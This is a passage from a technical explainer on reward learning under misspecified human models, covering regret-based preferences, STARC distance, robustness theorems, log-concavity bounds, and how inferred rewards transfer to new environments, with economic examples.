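The regret model was not perfect either. It gives equal weight to the reward within a clip, the value of the clip's starting position and the value of its final position. In a more flexible model, which had a loss of 0.55, people gave the final position's value almost as much weight as the reward, but the starting position's value only about half as much.

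### Mistaking a good decision for a good outcome

In the earlier example, the safe action is worth 6 and the risky one reaches a goal worth 10 half the time. The risky action is worth 5 on average, so its regret is 1 whether or not it succeeds. Someone who judges by regret has a 73% chance of preferring a clip of the safe action to any given clip of the risky one.

Suppose the safe action is known to earn 6 and the learner assumes that she adds up rewards. It infers that reaching the goal and missing it are each worth 5. This does no harm in the source environment, where the risky action is worth 5 on average. If success becomes certain, the planner still values the risky action at 5, so it plays safe and loses 4. The learned reward fails in the new environment, just as a reward of 8 for any bus ride failed after the roadworks.

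The general result is in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023). Both preference models put a sum over the clip's steps into the same formula. A learner that assumes summed reward, when people judge by regret, therefore recovers the advantage of each action:

A\*(s,a) = Q\*(s,a) − V\*(s).

The best action in each state has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative advantage. If a planner uses these advantages as rewards, the highest total it can get is 0, by taking the best action every time. The optimal policies are therefore the same as for the true reward.

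This argument uses neither the transition model nor the discount factor. Knox and colleagues count independence from the discount factor as a benefit, because choosing the wrong one can't then spoil the policy. But it is a serious problem for transfer. Whatever the dynamics of the target environment, the planner still gets 0 for the actions that were best in the source and a negative reward for any others, so the inferred reward just copies the source policy. In the original commute, going to the stop has an advantage of 0 and walking has an advantage of −1.2. After the roadworks, the planner therefore still goes to the stop, and loses 3.3.

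The same analysis may explain why assuming that people choose by summed reward has worked well for fine-tuning language models. The usual method chooses each reply by its immediate score and ignores later turns, which is the right way to use an advantage. Knox and colleagues mention better generalisation under new dynamics as one reason to learn a reward rather than an advantage, but they do not test this in their experiments.

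With limited data, the highest inferred advantage in a state is rarely exactly 0. Adding a constant to every step does not affect comparisons between clips of equal length, so those comparisons cannot determine the constant. But when the inferred advantage is used as a reward, the constant can determine whether a planner ends the task. If some loop has a positive total, the planner will circle forever, and if every loop has a negative total, it will head for an exit even when it should keep going. In 1,080 runs on small grids, using the inferred advantage as a reward changed performance in 75, and 73 of these fitted this explanation.

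Clips that continue after the task has ended, with a reward fixed at 0, help determine the constant. In the delivery task, without these clips in the human data, the learner that assumed summed reward produced a policy that scored −12.7, on a scale where acting at random scores 0 and the best policy scores 1. The learner that assumed regret scored 0.999 on the same data. A target environment that makes a new loop possible could bring the problem back even if the policy seemed to work in the source environment.

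Knox and colleagues also tested the rewards they had inferred from human comparisons on 100 other delivery grids with different layouts. They found no significant difference between the two preference models at any of seven amounts of data, although the learner that assumed summed reward failed about twice as often at two of them. This result does not necessarily contradict the argument about copied policies, because the learner could only assign fixed values to features such as coins and sheep. It could not give a move a different reward depending on where it led, so the inferred reward could include little of the value of future rewards. Moves also had deterministic outcomes on every grid, so the test did not cover changes in probabilities.

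### People who judge by luck

The opposite mistake is to assume that people judge decisions when they are judging results. Someone may prefer a clip of a lottery win even though buying the ticket was a bad decision. In tests with simulated preferences on 100 grids without chance events, assuming that preferences reflected regret when they came from summed reward did more harm than the reverse mistake.

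Suppose someone compares clips of a safe action and a risky action by their outcomes. She prefers the risky action to the safe one 98% of the time when the risk succeeds, and the safe action to the risky one 99.8% of the time when the risk fails. A learner that assumes she judges the decisions rather than the outcomes has to give the risky action the same value whether it succeeds or fails, so it can't fit both preferences.

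The learned reward then depends on which clips people saw. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that a Bradley–Terry learner with a wrong model converges to the closest fit to people's preferences, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If half of the risky clips show a success, the learner values the risky action at about 6.0 and, using the known odds of success, infers that the goal is worth 11.9. If nine in ten clips show a success, it infers 16.1. The true value is 10, and the person's preferences are the same in both datasets. Where the goal is certain and the alternative is worth 12, a planner using 16.1 picks the goal and gets 10 instead of 12.

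One response is to change how people compare clips so that their choices fit the learner's model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), without changing what people valued. Showing people each clip's regret or summed reward made their answers follow the chosen model closely, but this requires already knowing the reward. Training people to use one of the models also worked well, but when the researchers trained people on one task and then moved them to another, the training failed for one of the models, possibly because it was too tiring. Rewording the question had a significant effect only for some models in some settings.

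Another response is to assume less about what people know. The regret model requires people to know how good the best possible future is from every position in a clip. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a model between regret and summed reward, in which people only need to understand what would happen if the agent kept following the policy they are evaluating.

Any model of choice that includes future value requires the learner to calculate that value, so errors in the transition model and the discount factor can distort the learned reward. Suppose the person in the risky example judges by regret. The learner knows this, but thinks the risky action succeeds 90% of the time instead of 50%. It correctly values the action at 5, but infers that the goal is worth 5.6. If she judged by results and the learner knew that, it would infer 10 whatever it believed about the odds.

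## How large the error can be: worst cases and stability bounds

In most of the examples so far, the error in the reward was roughly proportional to the error in the learner's model. For instance, a learner that overestimates the chance of a punctual bus by one percentage point undervalues a punctual arrival by about 1%. Nobody will ever have a perfect model of another person or an environment, so it matters whether small errors always have small effects.

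Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the transition model or the discount factor, however small, can prevent the learned reward from being even roughly correct. Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, under certain assumptions, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model. These results seem to conflict, but they differ in which rewards the learner may infer and in how they measure the error.

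### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences in reward over all transitions, is an unreliable measure of how differently two reward functions rank policies. Doubling every reward can produce a large distance but changes no decision. If all the rewards are tiny, a reward function and its negative are close together even though they rank policies in opposite orders.

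Skalse and Abate use a distance called STARC (standardised reward comparison) instead. For a given transition model and discount factor, it takes three steps:

1. Among all the rewards that differ from the original only by potential shaping and next-state redistribution, find the one with the smallest Euclidean length.
2. Divide it by its length, so that scale no longer matters. (A reward that values all policies equally has length zero at this point and stays as it is.)
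3. Do the same for the other reward, and take half the Euclidean distance between the two results.

The distance is 0 if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in the reverse order. Otherwise it depends on the angle between the standardised rewards. An angle of 60 degrees gives a distance of 0.5, and a right angle gives 0.71.

Suppose someone repeatedly chooses among options worth 10, 9 and 0. With only one state, the first step in computing the distance subtracts the average reward. The demonstrator who pressed the wrong button 10% of the time led a Boltzmann learner to infer rewards of 2.89, 0 and 0, which are 0.46 from the true ones. When she pressed the worthless option slightly more often than the one worth 9, the distance was 0.51. The reward inferred in this second case ranks the worthless option above the one worth 9, so a distance of about 0.5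 is a serious error.

The STARC distance also bounds worst-case regret from above and below. Suppose a planner switches to a policy that the inferred reward ranks at least as high as the old one. The largest possible loss of true reward, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, lies between two constant multiples of the STARC distance, where the constants depend on the environment. Skalse and Abate show that any other measure with this property agrees with STARC up to constant factors, so their conclusions do not depend on this particular formula.

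### No error is small enough for a guarantee

Let g again be the process that turns a reward into behaviour, and f the process that the learner assumes. Skalse and Abate call f ε-robust to g if f and g differ and three conditions hold:

- Whenever f(R̂) = g(R), the rewards R̂ and R are at most ε apart.
- The learner's model f can explain any behaviour that g produces.
- Any two rewards that lead to the same behaviour under f are at most ε apart, so the learner would also have succeeded if its model had been right.

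For ε below 0.5, a Boltzmann-rational or soft-optimal model meets these conditions if and only if, for every true reward, the demonstrator behaves as the model predicts for some reward within ε of the true one. Except in the very simplest environments, the optimality model is not ε-robust to anything when ε is below some threshold.

Theorem 73 shows that if the learner's transition model differs at all from the true one, the learner's behavioural model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. Theorem 74 shows the same for any error in the discount factor, provided that actions have some effect on what happens next. The theorems apply to every behavioural model whose predictions stay the same under redistribution (for transition errors) or potential shaping (for discount errors), which includes all three standard models. They hold whether we measure the distance in the source environment, in the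 learner's mistaken version of it, or in some other environment. Theorems 62 and 63 show that, with any such error, the learner can't be sure of getting even the optimal policies right.

These theorems limit what anyone can guarantee. They do not show that a small modelling error usually leads to a distance of 0.5.

### Rewards that agree in one environment and conflict in another

The proofs rely on ambiguity. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) illustrates this with the slippery grid described earlier, where two in three moves go off diagonally. The grid's edges wrap around, and the reward depends only on the direction the agent actually moves. The two rewards in this table have the property the paper describes.

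| Actual movement | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Up-right or down-right | 1 | 2 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |
| Up-left or down-left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery grid, trying to go right earns 1 on average under reward A. It also earns 1 under reward B, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Trying to go left earns −1 under both, and trying to go up or down earns 0, so a demonstrator would behave the same way whichever reward she had. If the moves become reliable, she never moves diagonally, so going right earns 1 under A and −1 under B. The STARC distance between the two rewards is 0 on the slippery grid and 1 on the reliable one.

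Their example for discounting has three states. The agent can go directly from the first to the last or pass through the middle one, just as the commuter can walk to the office or go via the bus stop. Suppose we add 180 to her reward for going to the stop and subtract 200 from her reward for the bus ride. With a discount factor of 0.9, the changes cancel because 0.9 × 200 = 180, and going to the stop is still worth 7.2. With a factor of 0.91, they reduce the value of going to the stop by 2, from 7.28 to 5.28. Walking is worth 6, so the planner now chooses to walk. With larger reward changes, a smaller difference in the discount factor would have the same effect.

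Theorems 52 and 54 generalise these examples by showing that if the transition model or the discount factor changes at all, behaviour in the source environment does not determine which policies are optimal in the target. Theorems 53 and 55 show that, for any behaviour, some pairs of rewards that fit it have a distance arbitrarily close to 1 in the target. Changing the transition probabilities of one action in one state is enough. Redistribution can then make that action so good or so bad in the target that the ranking of policies depends mainly on how often they take it.

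These four theorems apply even when the learner's model is correct. The misspecification results follow from them by a short argument, which depends on where we measure the distance.

If the target environment differs from the source, some pair of true rewards leads to the same behaviour in the source but has a distance of nearly 1 when measured in the target. The learner infers the same reward whichever of the two is true, so the inferred reward must be at a distance of nearly 0.5 or more from at least one of them.

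If we measure the distance in the source environment, the mismatch is between that environment and the learner's mistaken model of it. Two of the rewards that fit the behaviour under that model are nearly opposite in the real environment, so the true reward can't be close to both.

The figure of 0.5 slightly understates the error. If two rewards point in opposite directions, any third reward is at least 0.71 from one of them, unless it gives all policies the same value.

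Even a learner with a perfect model has no useful worst-case guarantee in a new environment, so misspecification does not make the worst case there qualitatively worse. In the source environment, however, a correct Boltzmann or soft-optimal model guarantees the right ranking of policies. If the learner's transition model or discount factor is wrong by any amount, the learner cannot guarantee even a distance below 0.5 in that environment.

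### How extreme the reward has to be

The guarantee disappears so suddenly because the theorems do not limit the size of the rewards the learner might infer. Suppose the learner thinks 81% of buses are punctual when the true figure is 80%, and it correctly infers that a bus ride is worth 8 to the commuter. If it knows that arriving late is worth 0, it concludes that arriving on time is worth 9.88. With the correct odds, the ride then appears to be worth 7.9 instead of 8, and the planner still takes the bus.

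If the learner is not given the reward for a late arrival, it could equally well infer rewards of 160 for arriving on time and −640 for arriving late, since 0.81 × 160 − 0.19 × 640 = 8. With the correct odds, these rewards make the ride worth 0, so the planner walks and loses 1.2.

For an action with two possible outcomes, the gap between their rewards equals the change in the action's value divided by the error in the probability. Here that is 8/0.01 = 800, and if the error were ten times smaller, the gap would have to be 8,000.

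The formula for the distortion, (γP − γ̂P̂)V̂, leads to the same conclusion. The learner may choose any function V̂, so even a tiny modelling error can produce a huge distortion if V̂ is large enough. But if only the discount factor is wrong, the distortion is at most |γ − γ̂| times the largest absolute value of V̂. With an error of 0.01 and absolute values of at most 100, the distortion is at most 1 for any action. A learner that keeps V̂ within fixed limits therefore limits the distortion to a fixed multiple of its modelling error.

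Large rewards are not always artificial, though, and they can make a small error in a probability matter. Suppose a driver values a crash at −10,000, and a certain manoeuvre causes one crash in every 1,000 attempts. A learner that believes the rate is two in 1,000 infers that a crash is worth only −5,000. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the probability has halved the penalty for a crash. On a road where the manoeuvre causes one crash in every 100 attempts, a planner using the learned reward would calculate an expected penalty of 50 per attempt instead of 100.

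The proof for transition errors also requires rewards that depend on the next state. Restricting the learner to rewards of the form r(s,a) rules out redistribution, but potential shaping still leaves an error of γ(P − P')Φ under a new transition model P'. Φ can be arbitrarily large. The restriction can also exclude the true reward, for example when a commuter cares whether her bus is late.

Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of possible rewards to exclude the troublesome pairs. The restriction has to apply to both the true reward and the inferred one. If the true reward could be anything, giving the learner a rule, such as choosing the simplest reward that fits, does not help. For any rule, there is some true reward that is at least about 0.5 away from the rule's choice in a target with different dynamics. Knowing that the true reward is ordinary does not help either if the learner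 might still infer an extreme one. In the commuter example, assuming that lateness is worth 0 excludes the 160 and −640, but this is only useful if the assumption is true. Skalse and Abate point out that it is not straightforward to make sure the restricted set contains the true reward.

### Small errors in the observed behaviour

The learner can also be wrong about the demonstrator's behaviour. It usually has to estimate her policy from a limited number of choices, and she may depart slightly from the assumed model in many ways. Ideally, a small change in the policy would lead to only a small change in the inferred reward.

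Theorem 71 shows that a behavioural model guarantees that a small change in the policy causes only a small error in the learned reward exactly when rewards that are far apart always lead to policies that are far apart. Theorem 72 shows that no continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal models, has this property, however small the policy change and for any STARC distance between rewards below 1.

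The problem arises with people who are nearly indifferent. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 who values one option at 0.01 more than another chooses it 50.25% of the time. If she preferred the other option by the same amount, she would choose the first 49.75% of the time. The two rewards are opposites, with a STARC distance of 1, but to tell them apart the learner has to detect a difference of half a percentage point in how often she chooses the first option.

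Getting this person's preference wrong would reduce her reward by only 0.01 per choice, so we might want to exclude reward functions this small. Skalse and Abate prove that requiring every reward function to have the same Euclidean length is not enough. Potential shaping can account for almost all of that length, leaving the part that affects decisions as small as before. We have to set a minimum size for the part that affects decisions, which the first step of the STARC calculation isolates.

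Very large rewards cause a similar problem. A Boltzmann-rational person choosing among options worth 1,000, 500 and 0 almost always takes the first, and would still do so if the other two values were swapped. If the part of the reward that affects decisions is neither too small nor too large, a sufficiently small error in a Boltzmann or soft-optimal policy leads to only a small error in the source environment. This is because, within those limits, rewards that rank policies differently always produce measurably different behaviour.

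### When a better model guarantees a better reward

Hong and colleagues study a learner that infers only a few parameters θ, such as the value of a goal. It chooses the parameters that make the observed choices most probable under its model. They measure the error in the reward by the squared Euclidean distance between the inferred and true parameters.

They measure the error in the learner's model by its divergence from the demonstrator's actual policy. This is the average, over her choices, of

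log(actual probability of the choice / probability under the learner's model),

where the learner's model uses the true reward. The divergence is zero if the model is right and grows as it gives lower probabilities to what she does.

Theorem 2 of Hong and colleagues gives a worst case as bad as any in Skalse and Abate's work. It applies when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. For any assumed model and any set of observed actions, there is a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes, but whose parameters differ from the inferred ones by about half the largest possible distance. The observed actions are also the ones to which she gives the highest probability density. (Hong and colleagues state the bound as half the largest squared distance, but their proof supports only a quarter.)

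In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1. High numbers earn more reward if θ is close to 1, and low numbers earn more if θ is close to 0. The learner sees a single action, 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. But the demonstrator's θ is close to 0, and she has a bias that multiplies the probability density of actions extremely close to 1 by a billion. This hardly changes her policy if the affected interval is narrow enough. With a width of 10⁻¹², for example, she would choose an action inside it less than once in 1,000 attempts.

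Hong and colleagues consider this case unlikely in practice, because the bias has to fall on exactly the actions that the learner happens to observe. Their positive result excludes it with an assumption called strong log-concavity. As a function of the parameters, the log-probability of every action must curve downwards everywhere at a rate of at least some positive number c. Theorem 3 then gives

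average of ‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) × divergence,

where θ̂ is the learner's estimate and the average is over possible datasets.

With unlimited data, the learner's model fits her behaviour best at θ̂, so by log-concavity its fit at the true θ is worse by at least (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ‖². No model can fit her behaviour better than her actual policy does, so the model's fit at θ is also worse than her policy's by at least that amount. This gap is the divergence, which proves the bound.

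Suppose someone chooses between an option worth 0 and one worth θ, and the true θ is 1. She is Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.9, but the learner assumes β = 1 and so infers that θ is 0.9. The squared error is 0.01. The divergence is about 0.001, and c is about 0.197 if θ is known to lie between 0.9 and 1, so the bound is 0.0103. If θ could be anywhere between 0 and 4, c would fall to 0.018 and the bound would rise to 0.11. The bound is loose when the learner must allow for rewards that would make the person's choices almost certain, because the choice probabilities then barely change as θ varies.

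### What log-concavity excludes

Log-concavity fails in some ordinary situations. For example, Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where the value of going up is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Going up is the best choice if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Someone who often goes up could therefore have either a low or a high θ, and a small modelling error could move the learner's estimate from one to the other.

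The assumption also fails whenever the parameters allow potential shaping or next-state redistribution. Either one changes the reward without changing the predicted policy, so the log-probability of every action is flat in that direction and c is 0. Log-concavity therefore excludes the very ambiguity that Skalse and Abate's proofs about transition models and discount factors depend on. The learner that knew lateness was worth 0 had only one number to infer, and its error was small. When it also had to infer the value of lateness, a whole line of rewards fitted equally well, and Theorem 3 no longer applied.

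Hong and colleagues also assume that, under the true model, no other parameters explain the data as well as the true ones. They acknowledge that this assumption is rather strong, but treat ambiguity as a separate problem from misspecification. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate it, and that Hong and colleagues do not establish whether log-concavity normally holds. Hong and colleagues warn that relying on the bound when log-concavity fails could lead to catastrophically bad inferences without anyone noticing.

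### Bounds for false beliefs and short-sightedness

To apply Theorem 3 to particular mistakes, Hong and colleagues bound the divergence for soft-optimal demonstrators. Let |A| be the number of actions and |R|max the largest absolute reward. If the demonstrator's transition model differs from the learner's, the divergence is at most

2|A|·|R|max / (1−γ)² × Δ,

where Δ is the largest total difference between their next-state probabilities for any action. If she has discount factor γ and the learner assumes γ̂, it is at most

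2|A|·|R|max / ((1−γ)(1−γ̂)) × |γ − γ̂|.

Both bounds are proportional to the size of the mistake, but like Viano and colleagues' bound for mismatched dynamics, they are very loose when the discount factor is close to 1. With five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98, the second bound is 500. A divergence that large would mean that the learner's model typically gave the person's choices probabilities about e⁵⁰⁰ times too low. The formulas show that the error shrinks to zero as the model improves, but they help little in deciding whether a particular model is good enough.

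### Experiments with simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues tested whether ordinary biases behave as the positive result predicts. In three 8-by-4 grids, a simulated demonstrator could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or take a longer route past lava to a goal worth 3. Its moves went astray 30% of the time, and the correct discount factor was 0.98. The learner had to infer only the goal's value, choosing from 64 values between 1 and 4. The researchers calculated the demonstrator's behaviour exactly, so there was no sampling error.

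The demonstrators mentioned earlier underestimated how often moves went astray and favoured the dangerous route too much. Others had a discount factor that was too low and preferred the waypoint. For both biases, the error in the inferred value grew less than proportionally with the divergence.

The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, where the learner had to infer the horizontal position of the landing pad from 10,000 observations. Some of the simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the thrusters would accelerate the lander, and others had not finished learning to play.

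For the test with human data, ten people played a version of the game with simpler controls, and the researchers trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended not to allow for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner started with a model of a nearly optimal player, and the researchers gradually mixed in the imitation policy. As the share of human behaviour in the model increased, the error in the inferred position fell. There was no sign that a small remaining error in the model could cause a large error in the reward.

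This is encouraging evidence that natural biases don't resemble the adversarial one in Theorem 2. It is much weaker evidence against the ambiguity that Skalse and Abate describe, because the learner inferred only one number in each experiment. The test with human data also improved the model in an unusually favourable way, by mixing in more and more of the correct answer. A researcher who corrects one bias may leave others in place, and the inferred reward could get worse if the corrected bias had been offsetting another.

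### From an accurate reward to good performance

None of these experiments used the inferred reward to plan in a new environment. Hong and colleagues measure the error in the parameters rather than the resulting loss of reward because some environments amplify small disagreements between the inferred reward and the true one. They conclude that performance cannot be bounded without prior knowledge of the test environment.

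A small error in the parameters can lead to the worst available choice. Suppose the goal is worth 3, the learner infers 2.9, and the only alternative in the target environment is worth 2.95. The planner takes the alternative and loses 0.05, so its regret as a share of the gap between the best and worst choices is 1. If it faces this choice at every step with a discount factor of 0.99, its total discounted loss is 5.

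Conversely, a reward can have the wrong parameters and still be at STARC distance 0 from the true reward, because it ranks the options correctly. This happened when the learner that assumed the wrong temperature inferred 0.9 instead of 1 for an option whose alternative was worth 0.

For the absolute loss, Hong and colleagues' conclusion is too pessimistic if the target's discount factor γ' is fixed. Suppose the inferred reward for every possible transition is within e of the true one. The planner then misjudges the return of any policy by at most e/(1−γ'), so its regret is at most

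2e / (1−γ'),

whatever the transition model. With e = 0.1 and γ' = 0.99, the limit is 20. As γ' approaches 1, the limit grows without bound.

This guarantee requires the reward to be accurate for every transition that could matter in the target, including ones that were rare or impossible in the source. On a grid where moves are reliable, a demonstrator never moves diagonally, so her behaviour gives the learner no information about the reward for diagonal moves. A learner with few parameters can estimate this reward only by assuming that it follows from the rewards the learner can infer.

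## Which errors stay harmless when the environment changes

A wrong temperature is the only error discussed so far that stays harmless however the dynamics or the discount factor change. Each of the others can be harmless after one change and harmful after another. The harm depends on how the inferred reward differs from the true one when both are used in the target environment, whether the difference comes from a modelling error or from ambiguity.

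### The condition for harmless transfer

Write γ₂ and P₂ for the target's discount factor and transition model. A soft-optimal planner with the inferred reward r̂ behaves exactly as it should in the target if and only if

r̂ = c·r + Φ − γ₂P₂Φ

for some positive number c and some function Φ of states. The terms in Φ are potential shaping for the target. (Φ has the opposite sign from the earlier formula, which makes no difference because it can be any function.) The number c allows for a different scale, and the planner's entropy weight has to change by the same factor.

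To see that the condition is sufficient, let Q and V be the true soft values in the target for an entropy weight of 1, and try V̂ = cV + Φ as the planner's value function. Its value for each action is then

r̂ + γ₂P₂V̂ = c·r + Φ + cγ₂P₂V = cQ + Φ.

With an entropy weight of c, the state value computed from these action values is cV + Φ, so V̂ solves the planner's equation. The planner's policy is then exp((Q̂ − V̂)/c) = exp(Q − V), which is correct.

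The condition is also necessary. If the planner follows the right policy π, solving for both rewards in terms of that policy gives r̂ = c log π + V̂ − γ₂P₂V̂ and c·r = c log π + cV − γ₂P₂(cV). Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the condition, with Φ = V̂ − cV.

If rewards depend on the next state, the condition applies to their averages under P₂. This is why the reward of 8 for any bus ride failed after the roadworks, when the true average had fallen to 3.

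A planner that only maximises reward can still choose correctly when the inferred reward doesn't meet this condition. Suppose options worth 10, 9 and 0 appear in the inferred reward as 10, 2 and 0. In a single choice, shaping can only add the same amount to every option, so no combination of shaping and rescaling turns the true values into the inferred ones. The planner still picks the best option. More generally, suppose that c = 1 and r̂ misses the condition by at most e for any action. The earlier regret bound of 2e/(1−γ₂) then applies, so the planner still finds the best policy if that policy beats every other by more than the bound. With e = 0.1 and γ₂ = 0.9, the margin has to exceed 2.

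The only rewards that meet the condition in every environment are rescaled copies of the true reward plus a constant. The constant must still be added after the task ends, or it will affect how soon the planner finishes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour cite their earlier proof that exact transfer to every transition model in even a small region requires the learner to know the reward up to a constant.

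### Changes of environment when the learner's model is right

A learner with a correct soft-optimal model infers r̂ = r + Φ − γPΦ for some potential function Φ, where r is the true reward and γ and P are the discount factor and transition dynamics of the source environment. Whether r̂ transfers to a new environment depends on what changes.

**New starting states.** The condition doesn't depend on where the agent starts, so a new starting state does no harm if the demonstrator's behaviour there is known. But it can magnify an existing error. If a mistake loses 2 units of reward in a state the agent reaches on one day in 100, the average loss is 0.02 a day. It rises to 2 a day if the agent starts there every day.

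**New transition probabilities.** The part of the error that is no longer shaping is γ(P₂ − P)Φ. It is harmless if it is the same for every state and action, which can happen even when the change in probabilities is large. In a two-state example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, the chance of moving to one of the states falls from 75% to 25% whatever the agent does. Because the shift is the same everywhere, it only adds a constant to the reward. If the shift depends on the action, some choice of Φ generally makes the planner choose wrong actions.

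When the discount factor changes from γ to γ₂, the leftover part is (γ₂ − γ)PΦ. Kalouptsidi and colleagues give a matrix condition for when such a change is harmless for every Φ. The condition simplifies algebraically to all actions in a state having the same transition probabilities, so a new discount factor is certain to be harmless only if the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next.

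Removing actions from the environment doesn't stop the reward from transferring. The condition is a separate equation for each action in each state, so removing one deletes some of the equations and leaves the others true.

**Added actions.** A new action adds an equation that the demonstrations never tested. Suppose a taxi worth 7 now waits at the bus stop, and the commuter's reward is the shaped version, in which a punctual bus earns 0 and a late one −10. If an engineer enters the taxi's true reward, the planner compares 7 with the bus's expected shaped reward of −2 and takes the taxi, although the bus ride is really worth 8. This problem does not arise if the new action is equivalent to choosing among the old ones at random, with its reward and transition probabilities averaged using the same weights, because the shaping terms then average correctly too.

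**Newly reachable states.** If roadworks have always closed a footbridge, the commuter's behaviour gives no evidence of how much she would dislike crossing it. Any value the learner assigns to the crossing comes from its assumptions, for example that all bridges are alike.

### What economists can predict without knowing the payoffs

Economists call a forecast for a new environment a counterfactual. They say it is identified if every payoff function that fits the observed choices gives the same forecast. Kalouptsidi and colleagues work out which counterfactuals are identified when the economist has the right discount factor and transition model.

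Adding a known amount to the payoffs is safe because it changes the true and the inferred reward equally, so their difference is still potential shaping. A percentage change is generally unsafe because it also multiplies the shaping terms, by different amounts for different actions. Kalouptsidi and colleagues consider all changes that make each new payoff a weighted sum of old payoffs plus a known amount. They prove that only three kinds, and combinations of them, are safe whatever the transition probabilities: adding known amounts, multiplying every payoff by the same number, and raising or lowering every payoff equally.

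They illustrate this with a simulated firm that decides each period whether to be in a market. Entering costs 9, staying costs 5.5 per period, and leaving brings in 10 from selling equipment. The economist observes the firm's choices and its operating profits, which depend on demand, but doesn't observe these three amounts. The observations don't determine all three, so researchers usually set one of them to zero.

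Setting the resale value to zero makes the inferred entry cost −0.5, as if someone paid the firm to enter. Setting the cost of staying to zero makes the entry cost 113.5 and the resale value 120. Both versions fit the firm's behaviour perfectly because they differ from the true payoffs only by potential shaping. The potential is 0 when the firm is out of the market. When the firm is in, it is −10 in the first version and 110 in the second.

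The table shows the forecast chance that a firm outside the market enters when demand is low.

| Change | True payoffs | Resale value set to 0 | Cost of staying set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| Entry subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Entry subsidy of 10% | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| New pattern of demand | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% |
| Entry cost of another market | 91.4% | 81.7% | 100.0% |

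The two subsidies are equal because 10% of 9 is 0.9. But 10% of −0.5 is a small tax, and 10% of 113.5 is a subsidy of more than 11. The last row fails for a similar reason, since the economist also has to infer the other market's entry cost.

All three forecasts agree even though the new pattern of demand changes the transition probabilities. The potential depends only on whether the firm is in the market, and demand doesn't affect that once the firm has chosen, so the expected potential of the next state stays the same. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that many published forecasts about new market conditions are safe for this reason, provided that the assumed form of the payoffs is right.

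They find the same contrast in data on American farmland, where owners decide each year whether to plant crops. One estimate assumes no switching costs when a farmer leaves a field out of crops. The other drops this assumption and uses resale prices to measure what a field is worth to its owner. The data reject the assumption, but both estimates imply that cropland increases by about 0.57% in the long run for each 1% rise in crop returns.

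The estimate that assumes no such costs and the one based on resale prices disagree about a policy that resembles a fertiliser tax, which raises the cost of replanting a field by a tenth of the benefit of leaving it unplanted for a year. Cropland would grow by 32% under the first estimate and shrink by 16% under the second. They differ because the first puts the average cost of planting at $722 an acre straight after a crop and $2,584 after a year's rest. This makes the benefit of resting a field look negative, which turns the tax into a subsidy. The second gives $1,229 and $1,119, but it assumes that a field's price equals its value to the owner.

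Even when the data don't settle a forecast, they may narrow it down. In *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues study how much one can learn about an outcome when several payoff functions fit the data but imply different values for it.

All these guarantees hold only if the learner assumes the right discount factor. The demonstrator in the earlier example has a discount factor of 0.5 and can have C, worth 2, at once or B, worth 3, one step later. A learner that assumes 0.9 infers that B is worth 1.67. If B then gains a known bonus of 0.8, it is worth 0.5 × 3.8 = 1.9 to her, so she should still take C. But the planner calculates B's value as 0.9 × (1.67 + 0.8) = 2.2 and switches to it.

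### Measuring how different two environments are

Most changes of dynamics preserve the shaping terms only partly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure the disruption with angles. A reward function can be seen as a point in a space with one coordinate for each state-action pair. The rewards of the form Φ − γPΦ make up a flat surface through the origin, with one dimension per state. A different transition model gives a different surface, and the angles measure how far one is tilted from the other.

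Surfaces with many dimensions have several angles between them, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between a direction in one surface and a direction in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only directions at right angles to those already used. The smallest angle is always zero, because both surfaces contain the constant rewards. If the largest angle is small, everything that counts as shaping in one environment nearly counts as shaping in the other. Almost nothing except a constant counts as shaping in both if the second-smallest angle is large.

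A learner that has watched one expert therefore benefits when the largest angle, θ, is small. Suppose its reward fits the expert perfectly, and any two rewards it considers possible are at most a distance D apart. Then the part of its error that isn't shaping in the target has length at most D sin θ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the loss is at most this length squared, divided by 2η, where η measures how strongly the entropy bonus curves the objective. The loss is an average per step and includes the bonus.

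Skalse and Abate proved that any change in dynamics, however small, rules out a guarantee. This does not contradict Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result, because they limit the size of the rewards and bound the absolute loss rather than the ranking of policies.

Even so, the guarantee covers only very small errors. With 20 states, a discount factor of 0.9 and an entropy weight of 1, the paper's proven value of η is at most 0.0005. If D is 1, guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 then requires an angle of at most about half a degree. The paper also bounds the angle in terms of the difference between the two transition models. With five actions, that bound keeps the angle within half a degree only if the difference, measured as the greatest length it can give a vector of length 1, is below about 0.0006.

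With two experts in different environments, the second-smallest angle matters instead, and it should be large. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal for the inferred reward, the loss in any target is at most

ε̂ / (η σ sin²(θ₂/2)),

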